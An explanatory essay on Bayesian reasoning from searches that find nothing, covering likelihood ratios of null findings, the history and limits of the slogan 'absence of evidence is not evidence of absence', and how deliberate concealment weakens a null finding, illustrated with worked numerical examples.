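# Bayesian reasoning from a search that finds nothing when an adversary may be hiding

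## How Bayes' rule weighs a search that finds nothing

When a search finds nothing, either the thing is not there or the searchers missed it. Bayesian reasoning expresses the degree of belief in each explanation as a probability and revises it as findings come in. Search planners use this method to look for lost aircraft, and inspectors can use it to look for undeclared weapons. The weapons case is harder because somebody may be hiding the weapons. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but it is easiest to learn where nobody is hiding anything.

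Suppose a traveller has left home without her passport and asks a friend to look for it in her study. He searches for half an hour, then rings to say he found nothing. She wants to know how likely it is that the passport is in the study.

### The likelihood ratio of a null finding

The presence hypothesis, H, is that the passport is in the study, and the absence hypothesis is that it is not. The null finding, N, is that the friend searched and found nothing. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the search would find something if H is true. The false-alarm probability, f, is the chance that the friend would report finding something if H is false, which could happen if he mistook an expired passport for the current one.

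The calculation is simplest in odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its denial, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 and a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after the null finding:

P(H given N) = P(H) × P(N given H) / P(N)

P(not-H given N) = P(not-H) × P(N given not-H) / P(N)

Divide the first line by the second and P(N) drops out. What remains is the form that the philosopher James Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), calls the Odds Ratio Rule:

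posterior odds = prior odds × P(N given H) / P(N given not-H)

The prior odds are the odds on H before the finding and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The factor that turns one into the other is the likelihood ratio of the null finding. If the passport is in the study, the friend reports something with probability d and otherwise reports nothing, so P(N given H) is 1 − d. If the passport is elsewhere, he reports something with probability f, so P(N given not-H) is 1 − f. Therefore:

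likelihood ratio of the null finding = (1 − d) / (1 − f)

A ratio below 1 counts against H, a ratio above 1 counts in its favour, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Radar engineers need the same quantity when a return is too faint to register as a target. Cassady (2019) derives it in *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* and calls it the "complementary likelihood".

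Suppose the traveller thinks there is an even chance that the passport is in the study. Her friend would find it nine times in ten if it were there (d = 0.9), and he would raise a false alarm one time in twenty if it were not (f = 0.05). The ratio is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. Her prior odds were 1, so her posterior odds are also about 0.105, a probability of about 0.095. Counting cases gives the same answer. A thousand such searches would, on average, give the following results.

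| | Passport in the study | Passport elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend reports a find | 450 | 25 | 475 |
| Friend reports nothing | 50 | 475 | 525 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Of the 525 searches that end with nothing, 50 have missed a passport that was there, and 50/525 is 0.095.

A positive report would have multiplied the odds by d/f, here 18, and raised the probability to 450/475, or 0.947. Logarithms put the two results on one scale. In base 2, the logarithm of 18 is about 4.2 and that of 0.105 is about −3.2. The size of the logarithm is the evidential weight of the finding, so a ratio of 1 has no weight. Logarithms also turn the multiplication into addition, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, recommends as a way to judge the strength of evidence. A second null finding would add another −3.2 and lower the traveller's probability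 to about 0.011, but only if the second search would miss the passport independently of the first. The searches are not independent if, for example, the same friend does both and never thinks of opening the piano stool, because a passport hidden there would be missed each time.

### Why finding and not finding pull in opposite directions

Anyone who starts out uncertain about H and thinks a report of a find would raise its probability must, to be consistent, accept that a null finding lowers it. A find multiplies the odds of H by d/f, so it raises them only if d is greater than f. But then 1 − d is smaller than 1 − f, so a null finding multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is less than 1.

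*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses this argument against the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but only under certain conditions. One is that somebody actually searched. A man who never looks outside his cabin for bear tracks has almost no chance of seeing any, whether or not a bear came by. Both d and f are then close to zero and the ratio is close to 1, so his lack of evidence should barely change his belief about the bear. Forensic scientists use separate terms to make the same distinction. *More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?'* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) uses "negative evidence" for a trace that an examiner looked for and did not find, and "missing evidence" for cases with no information either way.

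The sizes of the two possible changes are also tied together. Before the friend rings, the traveller can work out that she has a 0.475 chance of hearing about a find, which would take her to 0.947, and a 0.525 chance of hearing that he found nothing, which would take her to 0.095. Weight each posterior by its chance and add:

0.475 × 0.947 + 0.525 × 0.095 = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5

This sum is her prior. The 0.45 is the probability that the passport is there and the friend finds it, and the 0.05 is the probability that it is there and he misses it. These are the only two ways for H to be true, so their probabilities add up to P(H) for any d and f. Joyce lists this identity as "Mixing" among the elementary consequences of conditional probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it "conservation of expected evidence" in his essay of that title.

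Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule is the witch trial described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women. Courts treated an evil life as proof of guilt, but they treated a good life the same way because witches were thought to feign virtue. If a court argues that a good life raises the probability of witchcraft, it must accept that an evil life lowers it. The rule also requires that if an unlikely result would change a belief a lot, the likely result must change it only a little.

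### Strong finds and weak null findings

Most searches that are at all difficult fit that last description. Suppose the friend only glances at the desk from the doorway, with d = 0.1 and f = 0.001 (again illustrative). If he sees a passport, the odds go up a hundredfold and the traveller's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99. If he sees none, the odds are multiplied by 0.9/0.999, about 0.90, and her probability falls only to 0.474, because nine times in ten the glance would miss a passport that was there.

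The same apparatus can fall at either end of this range, depending on how its operator sets it. Cassady gives two threshold settings for one radar. At the lower threshold d is 0.8 and f is 0.35, and at the higher one d is 0.5 and f is 0.08. Raising the threshold makes a detection stronger evidence of a target but makes a blank screen weaker evidence that there is none. From even prior odds, the probability of a target after a detection rises from 0.70 to 0.86. For a blank screen, his figures imply that the ratio rises from about 0.31 to about 0.54, which raises the probability of a target from 0.24 to 0.35.

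*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the general condition. In terms of d and f, if the prior odds are even and d is above f, a find makes presence more certain than a null finding makes absence whenever false alarms are rarer than misses (f smaller than 1 − d). The paper argues that clinical and psychological tests often meet this condition. In its experiment, 73 people rated short dialogues on topics such as public transport from 0 to 10. They also found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, but only slightly (4.53 against 4.27). The reliability of the source made a much larger difference (5.58 against 3.21).

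The positive finding has its advantage only if f is small and the searcher knows that it is. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, considers a survey of planets for chemical signs of life, where some unknown lifeless process might produce the same signs. If astronomers have no idea how common such processes are, they need at least about 10,000 planets before any result could give strong evidence for life (a factor above 10). Strong evidence of absence takes as few as nine planets, or 32 under another standard prior, provided that none shows the sign. The lifeless process scales the chance of a blank survey by the same factor whether or not life is present, so it cancels out of the null finding's ratio. The null finding depends heavily on Kipping's assumption that the detector never misses a sign above its threshold.

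A search that finds nothing is evidence against an object's presence only if the search could have detected it. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, apply this to alien probes. If the prior probability that a region holds no probe is 0.5, the probability after finding nothing is 1/(2 − s), where s is the share of the region's volume that astronomers have searched finely enough to see a probe. Searching half the volume this finely raises the probability to 0.67. If the instruments are too coarse to resolve a probe, it stays at 0.5 however much of the region they cover.

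The weight of a negative finding also depends on what the rival hypothesis predicts. In a case that Taroni and colleagues discuss, the prosecution holds that a woman spat several times on her attacker's T-shirt. Police arrest a man within twenty minutes, still in the same shirt, and the laboratory finds no DNA on it but his own. The likelihood ratio is the probability that her saliva would leave no recoverable DNA, which is below 1, so the finding favours the man. Had he changed his shirt straight after the attack, the finding would be neutral. If instead the attacker spat on the victim, and the two sides dispute only who the attacker was, a clean result from the victim's shirt is equally probable on either account and the ratio is 1.

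### Weight is not belief

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the finding as evidence, while the posterior probability also depends on the prior. Everyone who accepts the friend's values for d and f gets a ratio of 0.105 for his half-hour search. People who start with different priors reach the following posteriors.

| Probability of H before | Probability of H after the null finding |
|---|---|
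| 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 0.50 | 0.095 |
| 0.90 | 0.486 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 |

Someone who was 99 per cent sure that the passport was in the study can accept that the search is strong evidence against this and still conclude, correctly given her initial confidence, that it is probably there. She is wrong only if she says that the search provided no evidence.

Joyce calls the two ideas incremental evidence (how much a finding changes a belief) and total evidence (how strongly all the evidence together supports it). His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* is a drug test that catches 95 per cent of heroin users and wrongly flags 10 per cent of non-users. In a population where 3 per cent use heroin, a positive result raises the probability that a random person is a user more than sevenfold, but only to 22.7 per cent. Mistaking the strength of the test for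 the probability of the conclusion is the base-rate fallacy. It is as easy to commit when a thorough search finds nothing and someone treats the question as settled.

### Where the detection probability comes from

In a real search, somebody has to estimate d, and the search for Air France Flight 447 shows how much the result can depend on that estimate. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they turned this and three other failed searches into a probability map for the French accident investigators. They spread the prior probability over 75,000 possible positions, multiplied the weight of each by 1 − d for that position, and rescaled the total to 1. Nobody doubted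 that the wreck existed, so each failed search moved probability from searched water to unsearched water.

Stone and colleagues put d at 0.77 for the beacon search. They gave the sensors a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range and each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash, and allowed for the likelihood that the two beacons, mounted close together, would survive or fail together. Silence therefore multiplied the weight of every position within range by 0.23. The wreck was later found in water that the ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a charged battery, it gave no signal. If both beacons were dead, as Stone and colleagues think likely, the true d was zero and a month of silence should have left the map unchanged. They had suspected this and drawn a second map that assumed neither beacon worked, and the wreck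 lay in a high-probability area of that map.

They were more cautious about the first six days, when aircraft and ships looked for floating debris and saw none. This seemed so improbable under their assumptions that they assigned a 0.7 probability to the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons. With that allowance, 1 − d cannot fall below 0.7 anywhere on the map, however effective the search was calculated to be.

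The beacons failed by accident, and records of earlier crashes gave the analysts a survival rate to start from. Stephens gives an example of deliberate interference. A man looks for bear tracks around his cabin while a friend who likes to cover them up is staying with him. If the friend never misses a track, the snow will be clean whether or not a bear has visited, so clean snow has a likelihood ratio of 1. The man's eyesight and diligence haven't changed, but the friend has reduced d to zero. A government concealing a weapons programme can go further than the friend, since it can learn how the inspectors search and choose its hiding places accordingly. Searchers cannot measure the detection probability once and reuse it when someone is working to lower it.

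## The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence whenever the detection probability d is above the false-alarm probability f, because the null finding then has a likelihood ratio below 1. People who still believe in the thing often answer that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. This is literally false in such cases, but it can be so nearly true that the error doesn't matter, and in some other situations it is exactly true.

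### Who said it, and about what

Many people credit the slogan to the astronomers Carl Sagan and Martin Rees, but it is older than both. Who came first depends on how exact the wording has to be. MDWiki's *William Wright (missionary)* credits Wright with a shorter version, "absence of evidence is not evidence", and cites a paper on the Hittites in an 1888 volume of the Victoria Institute's journal. In *Ancient plates and pirate anchors*, the philosopher of geology Matthew Brewer dates the earliest near-version to 1887 and credits the full sentence to the geologist Thomas Sheppard, who printed it in *The Glacialists' Magazine* in December 1895.

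Sheppard was answering Henry Howorth, who doubted that glaciers had carried certain foreign boulders to England. Howorth thought Danish pirates had used them as anchors. If there had been a glacier, he asked, where was its moraine, the bank of debris that builds up at the front of moving ice? Sheppard replied that geologists had already identified a possible moraine, and that there could have been an ice sheet even without one. *Completing "absence of evidence..."* (Stephen Goranson, 2014) quotes a passage in which Sheppard attributes the slogan to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

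Two years later Bell himself argued from an absence. Some geologists believed that the sea had once covered much of Scotland. Bell replied that it would have left beaches, wave-worn cliffs and marine fossils all over the country, and that these were missing. His two views are consistent, though Brewer calls the second argument ironic. One moraine can easily vanish or escape notice, so d was low in that case. A sea that covers a country leaves so many traces that geologists would almost certainly have found some, so d was high.

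The slogan had reached astronomy by 1971, when a NASA study on detecting extraterrestrial life used it as an epigraph and credited Rees. Sagan included it in a list of fallacies in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). He was criticizing people who treat a claim as false because nobody has proved it, or as true because nobody has disproved it.

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, made the best-known political use of the slogan in Brussels on 6 June 2002. In NATO's transcript, Rumsfeld's *Press Conference* (2002), a journalist asks him to explain a remark that the real situation on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction was worse than the facts showed. Rumsfeld answers that intelligence agencies had sometimes learned of significant events two, six or even thirteen years late, so threat assessments left out the "unknown unknowns", the things nobody knew they were missing. He then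 gives the slogan as "another way to phrase that".

Later writers have tied the remark to Iraq more closely than the transcript does. Stephens describes it as a comment on United Nations inspectors' failure to find weapons there. But Iraq was refusing inspections at the time, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Rumsfeld says West must act against terrorist threat without 'absolute proof'*, so there was no current search for Rumsfeld to comment on. Iraq came up only near the end of the press conference, when another journalist asked about it.

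Rumsfeld's answer is reasonable as a point about d. If agencies often hear of events years late, their silence about a weapons programme shouldn't change anyone's mind much. But it is no reason to think the programme exists, since the agencies would be equally silent about a country that had none. By January 2003 the inspectors were back in Iraq, and Rumsfeld went further than the slogan. In *DoD News Briefing* (2003), he suggested that their failure to find anything new could itself be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating.

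### Not looking, not finding, and seeing that something is missing

People use the phrase "absence of evidence" for situations that have very different likelihood ratios. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a small library owns volume six of a series. Let H be that it does, and suppose that at any time 30 per cent of the library's books are out on loan. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

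On Sunday the library is shut and the blinds are down, so the reader can't look for volume six. She would have no evidence of it whether or not the library owned it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the slogan is exactly true.

On Monday the blinds are up, and she looks for the book through the window. If the library owns the book, there is a 0.7 chance that it is on the shelf. If it is on the shelf, there is a 0.1 chance that she recognises it from that distance. Her detection probability is therefore 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. She doesn't see the book. If she never mistakes another book for it, the likelihood ratio for the library owning the book, against not owning it, is 0.93.

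On Tuesday she goes in, finds the shelf and sees volume five next to volume seven, so she knows that volume six isn't there. H can be true only if somebody has borrowed it, so the ratio is 0.3.

In a 2009 paper on the slogan, the philosopher Elliott Sober uses a notation that captures the difference between Monday and Tuesday. Let E be the statement that volume six is on the shelf, and O(E) the statement that the reader observes this. On Monday she fails to observe E, which is not-O(E). On Tuesday she observes that E is false, which is O(not-E). The second is stronger because it rules out that the book was there and she missed it. Searchers can seldom make the second kind of observation, because they would have to examine every place where the trace could be, well enough to be sure of seeing it.

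Sober adds that people who fail to observe one thing have usually observed another, and should use the more specific description of what they observed. If the reader on Monday could make out volumes one to five, she has learned that the library collects the series. That may raise the probability of H by more than her failure to see volume six lowers it. Similarly, an expedition that doesn't find the kind of fossil it wanted has often found others, which may count for or against its hypothesis.

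### Sober's model

Sober's main example is about ancestry. Let H be the hypothesis that two living species have a common ancestor, and its denial that their ancestry is separate. If they have a common ancestor and evolution proceeds by small steps, then animals intermediate in form between the two species must once have lived. A fossil of such an animal would therefore support H. Sober asks whether failing to find one counts against H.

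The model has two links, one from the ancestry to the intermediate animals and one from the animals to an observation by somebody today. Under common ancestry the animals certainly existed. Under separate ancestry they may have existed anyway, with probability q, because one lineage might have wandered into the intermediate range. If the animals existed, the probability that a search turns up a fossil of one is a, and Sober takes a to be the same on both hypotheses. If they never existed, the search finds no such fossil. So:

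P(observation given H) = a

P(observation given not-H) = qa

In the terms used so far, a is the detection probability d and qa is the false-alarm probability f. A false alarm here involves no mistake by the diggers. The fossil is genuine, but the two species had separate origins. The ratios follow:

likelihood ratio of a find = a / qa = 1/q

likelihood ratio of the null finding = (1 − a) / (1 − qa)

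Sober inverts the second ratio to (1 − qa)/(1 − a), which measures how strongly the null finding favours separate ancestry. That strength depends almost entirely on a, the probability of discovering the fossil if it exists. In the ratio for a find, a cancels out, so once somebody has the fossil, it no longer matters how unlikely they were to discover it.

Sober shows this with two pairs of numbers. In the first, the chance of observing an intermediate is 0.9 under common ancestry and 0.1 under separate ancestry. A find then favours common ancestry by a factor of 9, and a null finding favours separate ancestry by the same factor. In the second pair, the chances are 0.009 and 0.001. A find still favours common ancestry by a factor of 9, but a null finding favours separate ancestry by a factor of only 0.999/0.991, or about 1.008.

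Both pairs have a q of one ninth and differ only in a. The table keeps q at that value and varies a. The rows for 0.009 and 0.9 are Sober's cases, and the others are illustrative.

| a | Likelihood ratio of the null finding | Probability of H after it, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.009 | 0.992 | 0.498 |
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.476 |
| 0.5 | 0.529 | 0.346 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
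| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A find would raise the probability to 0.9 in every row except the first, where no find can happen.

Sober acknowledges that assuming a is the same on both hypotheses is a simplification. Common ancestry may imply that intermediates were more numerous or lasted longer, in which case a search would be more likely to find one if H were true. Both outcomes would then be somewhat stronger evidence, but the pattern would not change.

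### The slogan as a limit

The slogan is exactly true when a is 0, because finding nothing is not evidence if the search could not have found anything. It is nearly true when a is small and badly wrong when a is large. It is also exactly true when q is 1, but then finding a fossil wouldn't have been evidence of common ancestry either.

The nearly true cases can be put as a limit. Let r be the likelihood ratio of a find, d/f, so that f is d/r. The likelihood ratio of the null finding is then:

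(1 − d) / (1 − d/r)

If r is fixed and d shrinks towards zero, the numerator and denominator both approach 1, and so does the ratio, however large r is. Even if a find would be conclusive (f = 0), the ratio is 1 − d, which is close to 1 for a poor search. When d is small, the natural logarithm of the ratio is approximately −(d − f), so the evidential weight of the null finding is about d − f. In Sober's second case that is 0.008, while a find has a weight of 2.2, about 270 times as much.

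Sober thinks this explains why people keep repeating the slogan even though it is false. When something makes only a small difference, he writes, it "often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference". He compares the slogan to saying that a white shoe is no evidence that all ravens are black. On many Bayesian accounts the shoe is evidence, but too weak to mention.

The slogan stops being harmless when there are many searches. In Sober's second case, one dig has a 0.009 chance of finding an intermediate that existed. If the digs are independent, 255 of them have a 0.9 chance of finding one, and finding nothing in all 255 lowers the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.1. Someone who used the slogan to dismiss each dig in turn would still put the probability at 0.5.

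The digs have to be independent. Zoologists believed that the coelacanth, a fish known from fossils, had died out in the Cretaceous, because no later fossils or living specimens had turned up. In 1938 somebody caught one off South Africa. If all the earlier searches had missed the fish for the same reason, counting them separately would have greatly overstated the case for extinction.

### Direction without size

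Stephens concludes that the slogan is false and proves it from three assumptions. First, the searcher is not already certain of H. Second, she is more likely to observe the evidence if H is true than if it is false, so d is greater than f. Stephens calls this assumption Genuine Evidence. Third, she takes account of everything she knows, including any friend who covers up bear tracks. Under these assumptions, the null finding must lower the probability of H, for the reason already given.

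The proof is valid for any prior, as long as H is neither certain nor impossible. But it establishes only the direction of the change in probability, as Stephens notes in his first caveat. All three of his assumptions can hold in Sober's second case, where the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.498, so someone who applied the slogan to that search would be wrong by only 0.002.

Stephens thinks the assumptions are plausible for the United Nations inspectors in Iraq, the search for intelligent life elsewhere, and the dog in Arthur Conan Doyle's "Silver Blaze". Sherlock Holmes infers from the dog's silence that the intruder was no stranger, which is convincing because dogs usually bark at strangers. For the inspectors, the third assumption requires including whatever they knew about hiding, which may make d low.

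He also gives two explanations for the slogan's popularity, and each identifies something true in it. One is that people have deduction in mind, and nobody can deduce that a thing doesn't exist merely from having no evidence of it. The philosopher Douglas Walton noted that the deduction works if we add the premise that the searcher would have evidence of the thing if it existed. This premise sets d to 1, which makes the likelihood ratio zero. In most searches d is below 1, so a null finding can be strong evidence but not proof.

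The other explanation comes from statistics. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo and finds no significant difference. The trial's power, which corresponds to d, is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Its significance level, which corresponds to f and is often 0.05, is the chance of declaring an effect when there is none. Stephens points out that a reader cannot work out the power from the significance level. For example, at a significance level of 0.05, a null result has a ratio of 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, if the power is 0.8, but 0.85/0.95, or 0.89, if the power is only 0.15. Both trials would report "no significant difference", so the slogan is a useful caution for a reader who knows nothing else about them.

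### When nobody agrees on the detection probability

On Sober's reading, the slogan is a loose way of saying that absence of evidence is usually weak evidence of absence. Michael Strevens finds this unsatisfying in *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008), a comment on Sober's paper. Statisticians wear the slogan on T-shirts, and he doubts that they would advertise a sentence that is false by their own standards. He suggests they mean that absence of evidence is typically not objective evidence of absence. He defines evidence as objective to the extent that its likelihood ratio is, which for his purposes means that investigators agree on the ratio's value.

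His argument is easiest to follow with the simpler hypothesis that a particular intermediate animal once existed. Everybody agrees that f is zero, since an animal that never lived leaves no fossils. But d depends on where the animal lived, what ate it, how its remains might have fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Specialists will judge these probabilities differently.

Suppose, for illustration, that a dig has a 0.5 chance of success if the animal lived in wetlands and a 0.01 chance if it lived in the hills. One palaeontologist is 80 per cent sure of wetlands, so her d is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.402. Her colleague is 80 per cent sure of hills, so his d is 0.108. A fossil would convince both of them completely, because the ratio is infinite when there are no false alarms. An empty dig has a ratio of 0.598 for her and 0.892 for him. They agree that it counts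 against the animal's existence, but disagree about how much. Strevens thinks agreement on the direction alone is worthless, because they can't use it to work out whether the animal never existed or they haven't looked hard enough.

The same asymmetry appears when the hypothesis is common ancestry. Strevens splits the chance of a find into three parts: that the animal existed, that it fossilised and that the expedition discovered the fossil. If the last two are equally probable on both hypotheses, they cancel out of the ratio for a find, which removes most of the disagreement, but they do not cancel out of the ratio for a null finding. The term a cancels in the same way in Sober's model. Strevens uses the cancellation to explain why investigators can agree about what a fossil find shows and still disagree about what a failure to find one shows.

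One objection to Strevens's reading is that the asymmetry can be reversed. In Kipping's survey of planets, uncertainty about lifeless processes weakens only a positive result. Strevens's reading therefore fits searches where d is disputed, as it is for fossils and usually for hidden weapons, but it doesn't hold for every absence.

Strevens himself raises a more serious difficulty. On his account, no amount of fruitless searching could be scientific evidence against a thing's existence unless the searchers had explored the whole space. He calls this "a rather extreme doctrine", says that he is interpreting the slogan and not defending it, and concedes that it may go a little too far.

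It does go too far, because investigators can agree on a limit without agreeing on a value. After one empty dig, both palaeontologists must accept a ratio of 0.892 or lower. If the site is large and each dig succeeds or fails independently once the habitat is fixed, ten empty digs bring her ratio down to 0.18 and his to 0.72. Their ratios are further apart than before, which supports Strevens's worry, but the maximum they both accept has fallen. After about 207 empty digs, even his ratio is down to 0.1.

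Strevens's best answer would be to question the 0.01. Suppose the colleague thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an animal of this kind could not have fossilised at all. Then his ratio can never fall below 0.3, however many digs find nothing. The Air France analysts' allowance for an ineffective debris search limited the weight of that search in the same way. More searches of the same kind cannot show investigators how large such an allowance should be. They need information about the search itself, such as how often similar animals have left fossils that somebody later found.

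### Absences that were never surprising

Geologists also argue from absences when they had little reason to expect a find. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* (2024), objects that accounts like Sober's cannot explain why this is good practice. On these accounts, which he calls the Probabilistic View, an absence is strong evidence only if a find was highly expected, and is otherwise weak and often negligible.

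His case is when plate tectonics began. Some rocks, such as blueschist, seem to form only where one plate slides beneath another. Apart from a few older examples of one rock type, geologists find the main indicators only in rocks from the last billion years or so. The geologist Robert Stern first inferred from this that plate tectonics started about then, and later proposed an additional, earlier episode followed by a long quiet interval. Stern's critics, some of whom quote the slogan, reply that older blueschist may have eroded away, or that the hotter early Earth may have recycled it or never produced it.

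Brewer doubts that anybody can strongly expect to find traces from so long ago. He still thinks geologists should treat their absence as evidence, because doing so gives them a framework for testing other assumptions. He calls this the Pragmatic View. For example, Stern had to ask how erosion affects different rocks, and his opponents had to explain where the blueschist went.

The history he tells can also support the view he is criticising. Stern makes two main arguments that d, the detection probability, is high. The first is that erosion should affect the various indicator rocks differently, so if it had destroyed most of them, their frequencies over time would no longer match. Stern finds that they do match. The second is that good evidence survives from before and after the quiet interval, so evidence from the interval should have survived too. Brewer objects that some other process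 could have destroyed all the rocks equally, or that a catastrophe could have struck during the interval. These are reasons to think that d is lower than Stern believes. Both sides are arguing about d, as they should if the weight of the absence depends on it.

On the probabilistic account, an absence can also be evidence when a find was unlikely. To illustrate again, if d is 0.3 and f is zero, a null finding has a ratio of 0.7, which is modest but not trivial. Three independent absences of that strength have a combined ratio of 0.34, and ten have 0.03. Bell made the same point about the sea over Scotland when he argued that where some of its traces were missing, others should have survived. The difficulty for Stern is independence, since if a single process destroyed all the indicator rocks, their absences would count as only one piece of evidence.

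Brewer has a good reply, which is that somebody has to do this work before anyone knows what d is. If geologists had dismissed the missing blueschist as uninformative, they might never have studied how it forms and survives, and its absence could not later have become strong evidence. In his essay he says he doesn't wish to dismiss the Probabilistic View, and that a hypothesis can be worth pursuing even if it is probably false.

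But that is a reason to investigate a hypothesis, not to believe it. Brewer blurs the difference when he argues that scientists should act as if the hypothesis supported by the absence were true, and that this is no more subjective than ordinary Bayesian confirmation. A geologist who works on Stern's hypothesis for a few years and finds that it is wrong has still learned something about blueschist. But a government deciding how to respond to a weapons search that found nothing needs to know how probable it is that the weapons exist, and that probability doesn't depend on how fruitful it would be to assume they don't.

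## What happens to the likelihood ratio when the target may be hidden

When somebody may be hiding the target, a searcher has a high probability of detecting it if nobody has hidden it and a low probability if somebody has. She doesn't know which probability applies, but she can average the two, weighting each by her prior probability that it applies.

Suppose customs officers stop a lorry and assign a probability of 0.5 to H, the hypothesis that it is carrying smuggled cigarettes. (All figures for the lorry are illustrative.) A smuggler can stack the cartons among ordinary cargo or build a secret compartment for them. The concealment hypothesis is the version of H in which somebody is deliberately hiding the target from this search. Here, it means that the lorry has cigarettes in a secret compartment. The concealment share, c, is the probability, set before the search, that somebody is hiding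 the target if it exists. The officers think that four in five smugglers use compartments, so c is 0.8.

A routine search finds 90 per cent of the loads in ordinary cargo but only 5 per cent of those in compartments. The officers report a find only when they have the cigarettes in their hands, so the false-alarm probability f is zero.

### Averaging the two detection probabilities

If there are cigarettes on board, the search can miss them in a compartment or miss them in the cargo. Write d(hidden) and d(unhidden) for the two detection probabilities. Then:

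P(N given H) = c × [1 − d(hidden)] + (1 − c) × [1 − d(unhidden)]

With no false alarms, a search of a lorry without cigarettes always ends with nothing. P(N given not-H) is therefore 1, and the expression above is also the likelihood ratio of the null finding. Multiplying it out gives:

likelihood ratio = 1 − [c × d(hidden) + (1 − c) × d(unhidden)]

The part in square brackets is d, the detection probability for H as a whole, which is the average of the two detection probabilities weighted by the concealment share. For the lorry it is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.22, so the ratio is 0.78. The officers started with even odds, so after finding nothing their odds on H are 0.78, and the probability of H has fallen from 0.50 to 0.44.

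If smugglers never used compartments, finding nothing in the same search would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and would have lowered the probability of H to 0.09. The possibility of a compartment cuts the evidential weight of finding nothing to about a ninth of what it would otherwise be.

Another arrangement of the same formula separates the effect of hiding from the rest:

likelihood ratio = [1 − d(unhidden)] + c × [d(unhidden) − d(hidden)]

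The first term is the ratio if nobody hides anything, which is 0.1 here. The second is the concealment share times the amount by which hiding lowers the chance of detection, or 0.8 × 0.85. Because these are multiplied, hiding has little effect on the ratio if it is either rare or ineffective. The table keeps d(unhidden) at 0.9 and gives the ratio for various values of the other two.

| Concealment share (c) | d(hidden) = 0.5 | d(hidden) = 0.05 | d(hidden) = 0 |
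|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1 |

If officers find half of all compartments, the ratio never rises above 0.5, even if every smuggler has one. If compartments are impossible to find but only half the smugglers have one, the ratio is 0.55. The ratio gets close to 1 only when nearly every smuggler has a compartment and officers almost never find them. It cannot exceed 1 when f is zero, so in this model a null finding never counts in favour of H.

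### How H can lose while the concealment hypothesis gains

The officers have found nothing. One says the lorry is now less likely to be carrying cigarettes, and another says it is now more likely to have a secret compartment full of them. A count of 1,000 such searches shows that both are right.

| | Search finds cigarettes | Search finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes in a compartment | 20 | 380 | 400 |
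| Cigarettes in the cargo | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No cigarettes | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Of the 890 searches that find nothing, 390 missed a load, so the probability of H is 390/890, or 0.44. In 380 of the 890, the load is in a compartment, so the probability of the concealment hypothesis is 380/890, or 0.43, up from 0.40 before the search.

The search has lowered the probability that the cigarettes are in the cargo from 0.10 to 0.01. Of the 0.09 lost, about 0.03 moves to the compartment, which is still part of H. The other 0.06 moves to there being no cigarettes, so the probability of H falls by that amount.

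The probabilities of a compartment after a find and after an empty search, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the prior of 0.40. A find would have lowered the probability to 0.18, because 90 of the 110 finds are in the cargo.

The exact condition comes from Bayes' rule. For any version V of the hypothesis:

P(V given N) = P(V) × P(N given V) / P(N)

When the search finds nothing, V becomes more probable if P(N given V) is greater than P(N). P(N) is the average probability of finding nothing across all the possibilities, weighted by their prior probabilities, and here it is 0.89. Finding nothing had a probability of 0.95 under the concealment hypothesis, which therefore becomes more probable, and 0.78 under H as a whole, which becomes less probable.

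Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, shows that this follows the same arithmetic as the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A type that leaves more descendants than the population average takes up a larger share of the next generation, even if another type leaves more still. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) matches the two term by term, with fitness corresponding to the likelihood and mean fitness to P(N). It also repeats Shalizi's caution that many things grow in proportion like this without being Bayesian inference.

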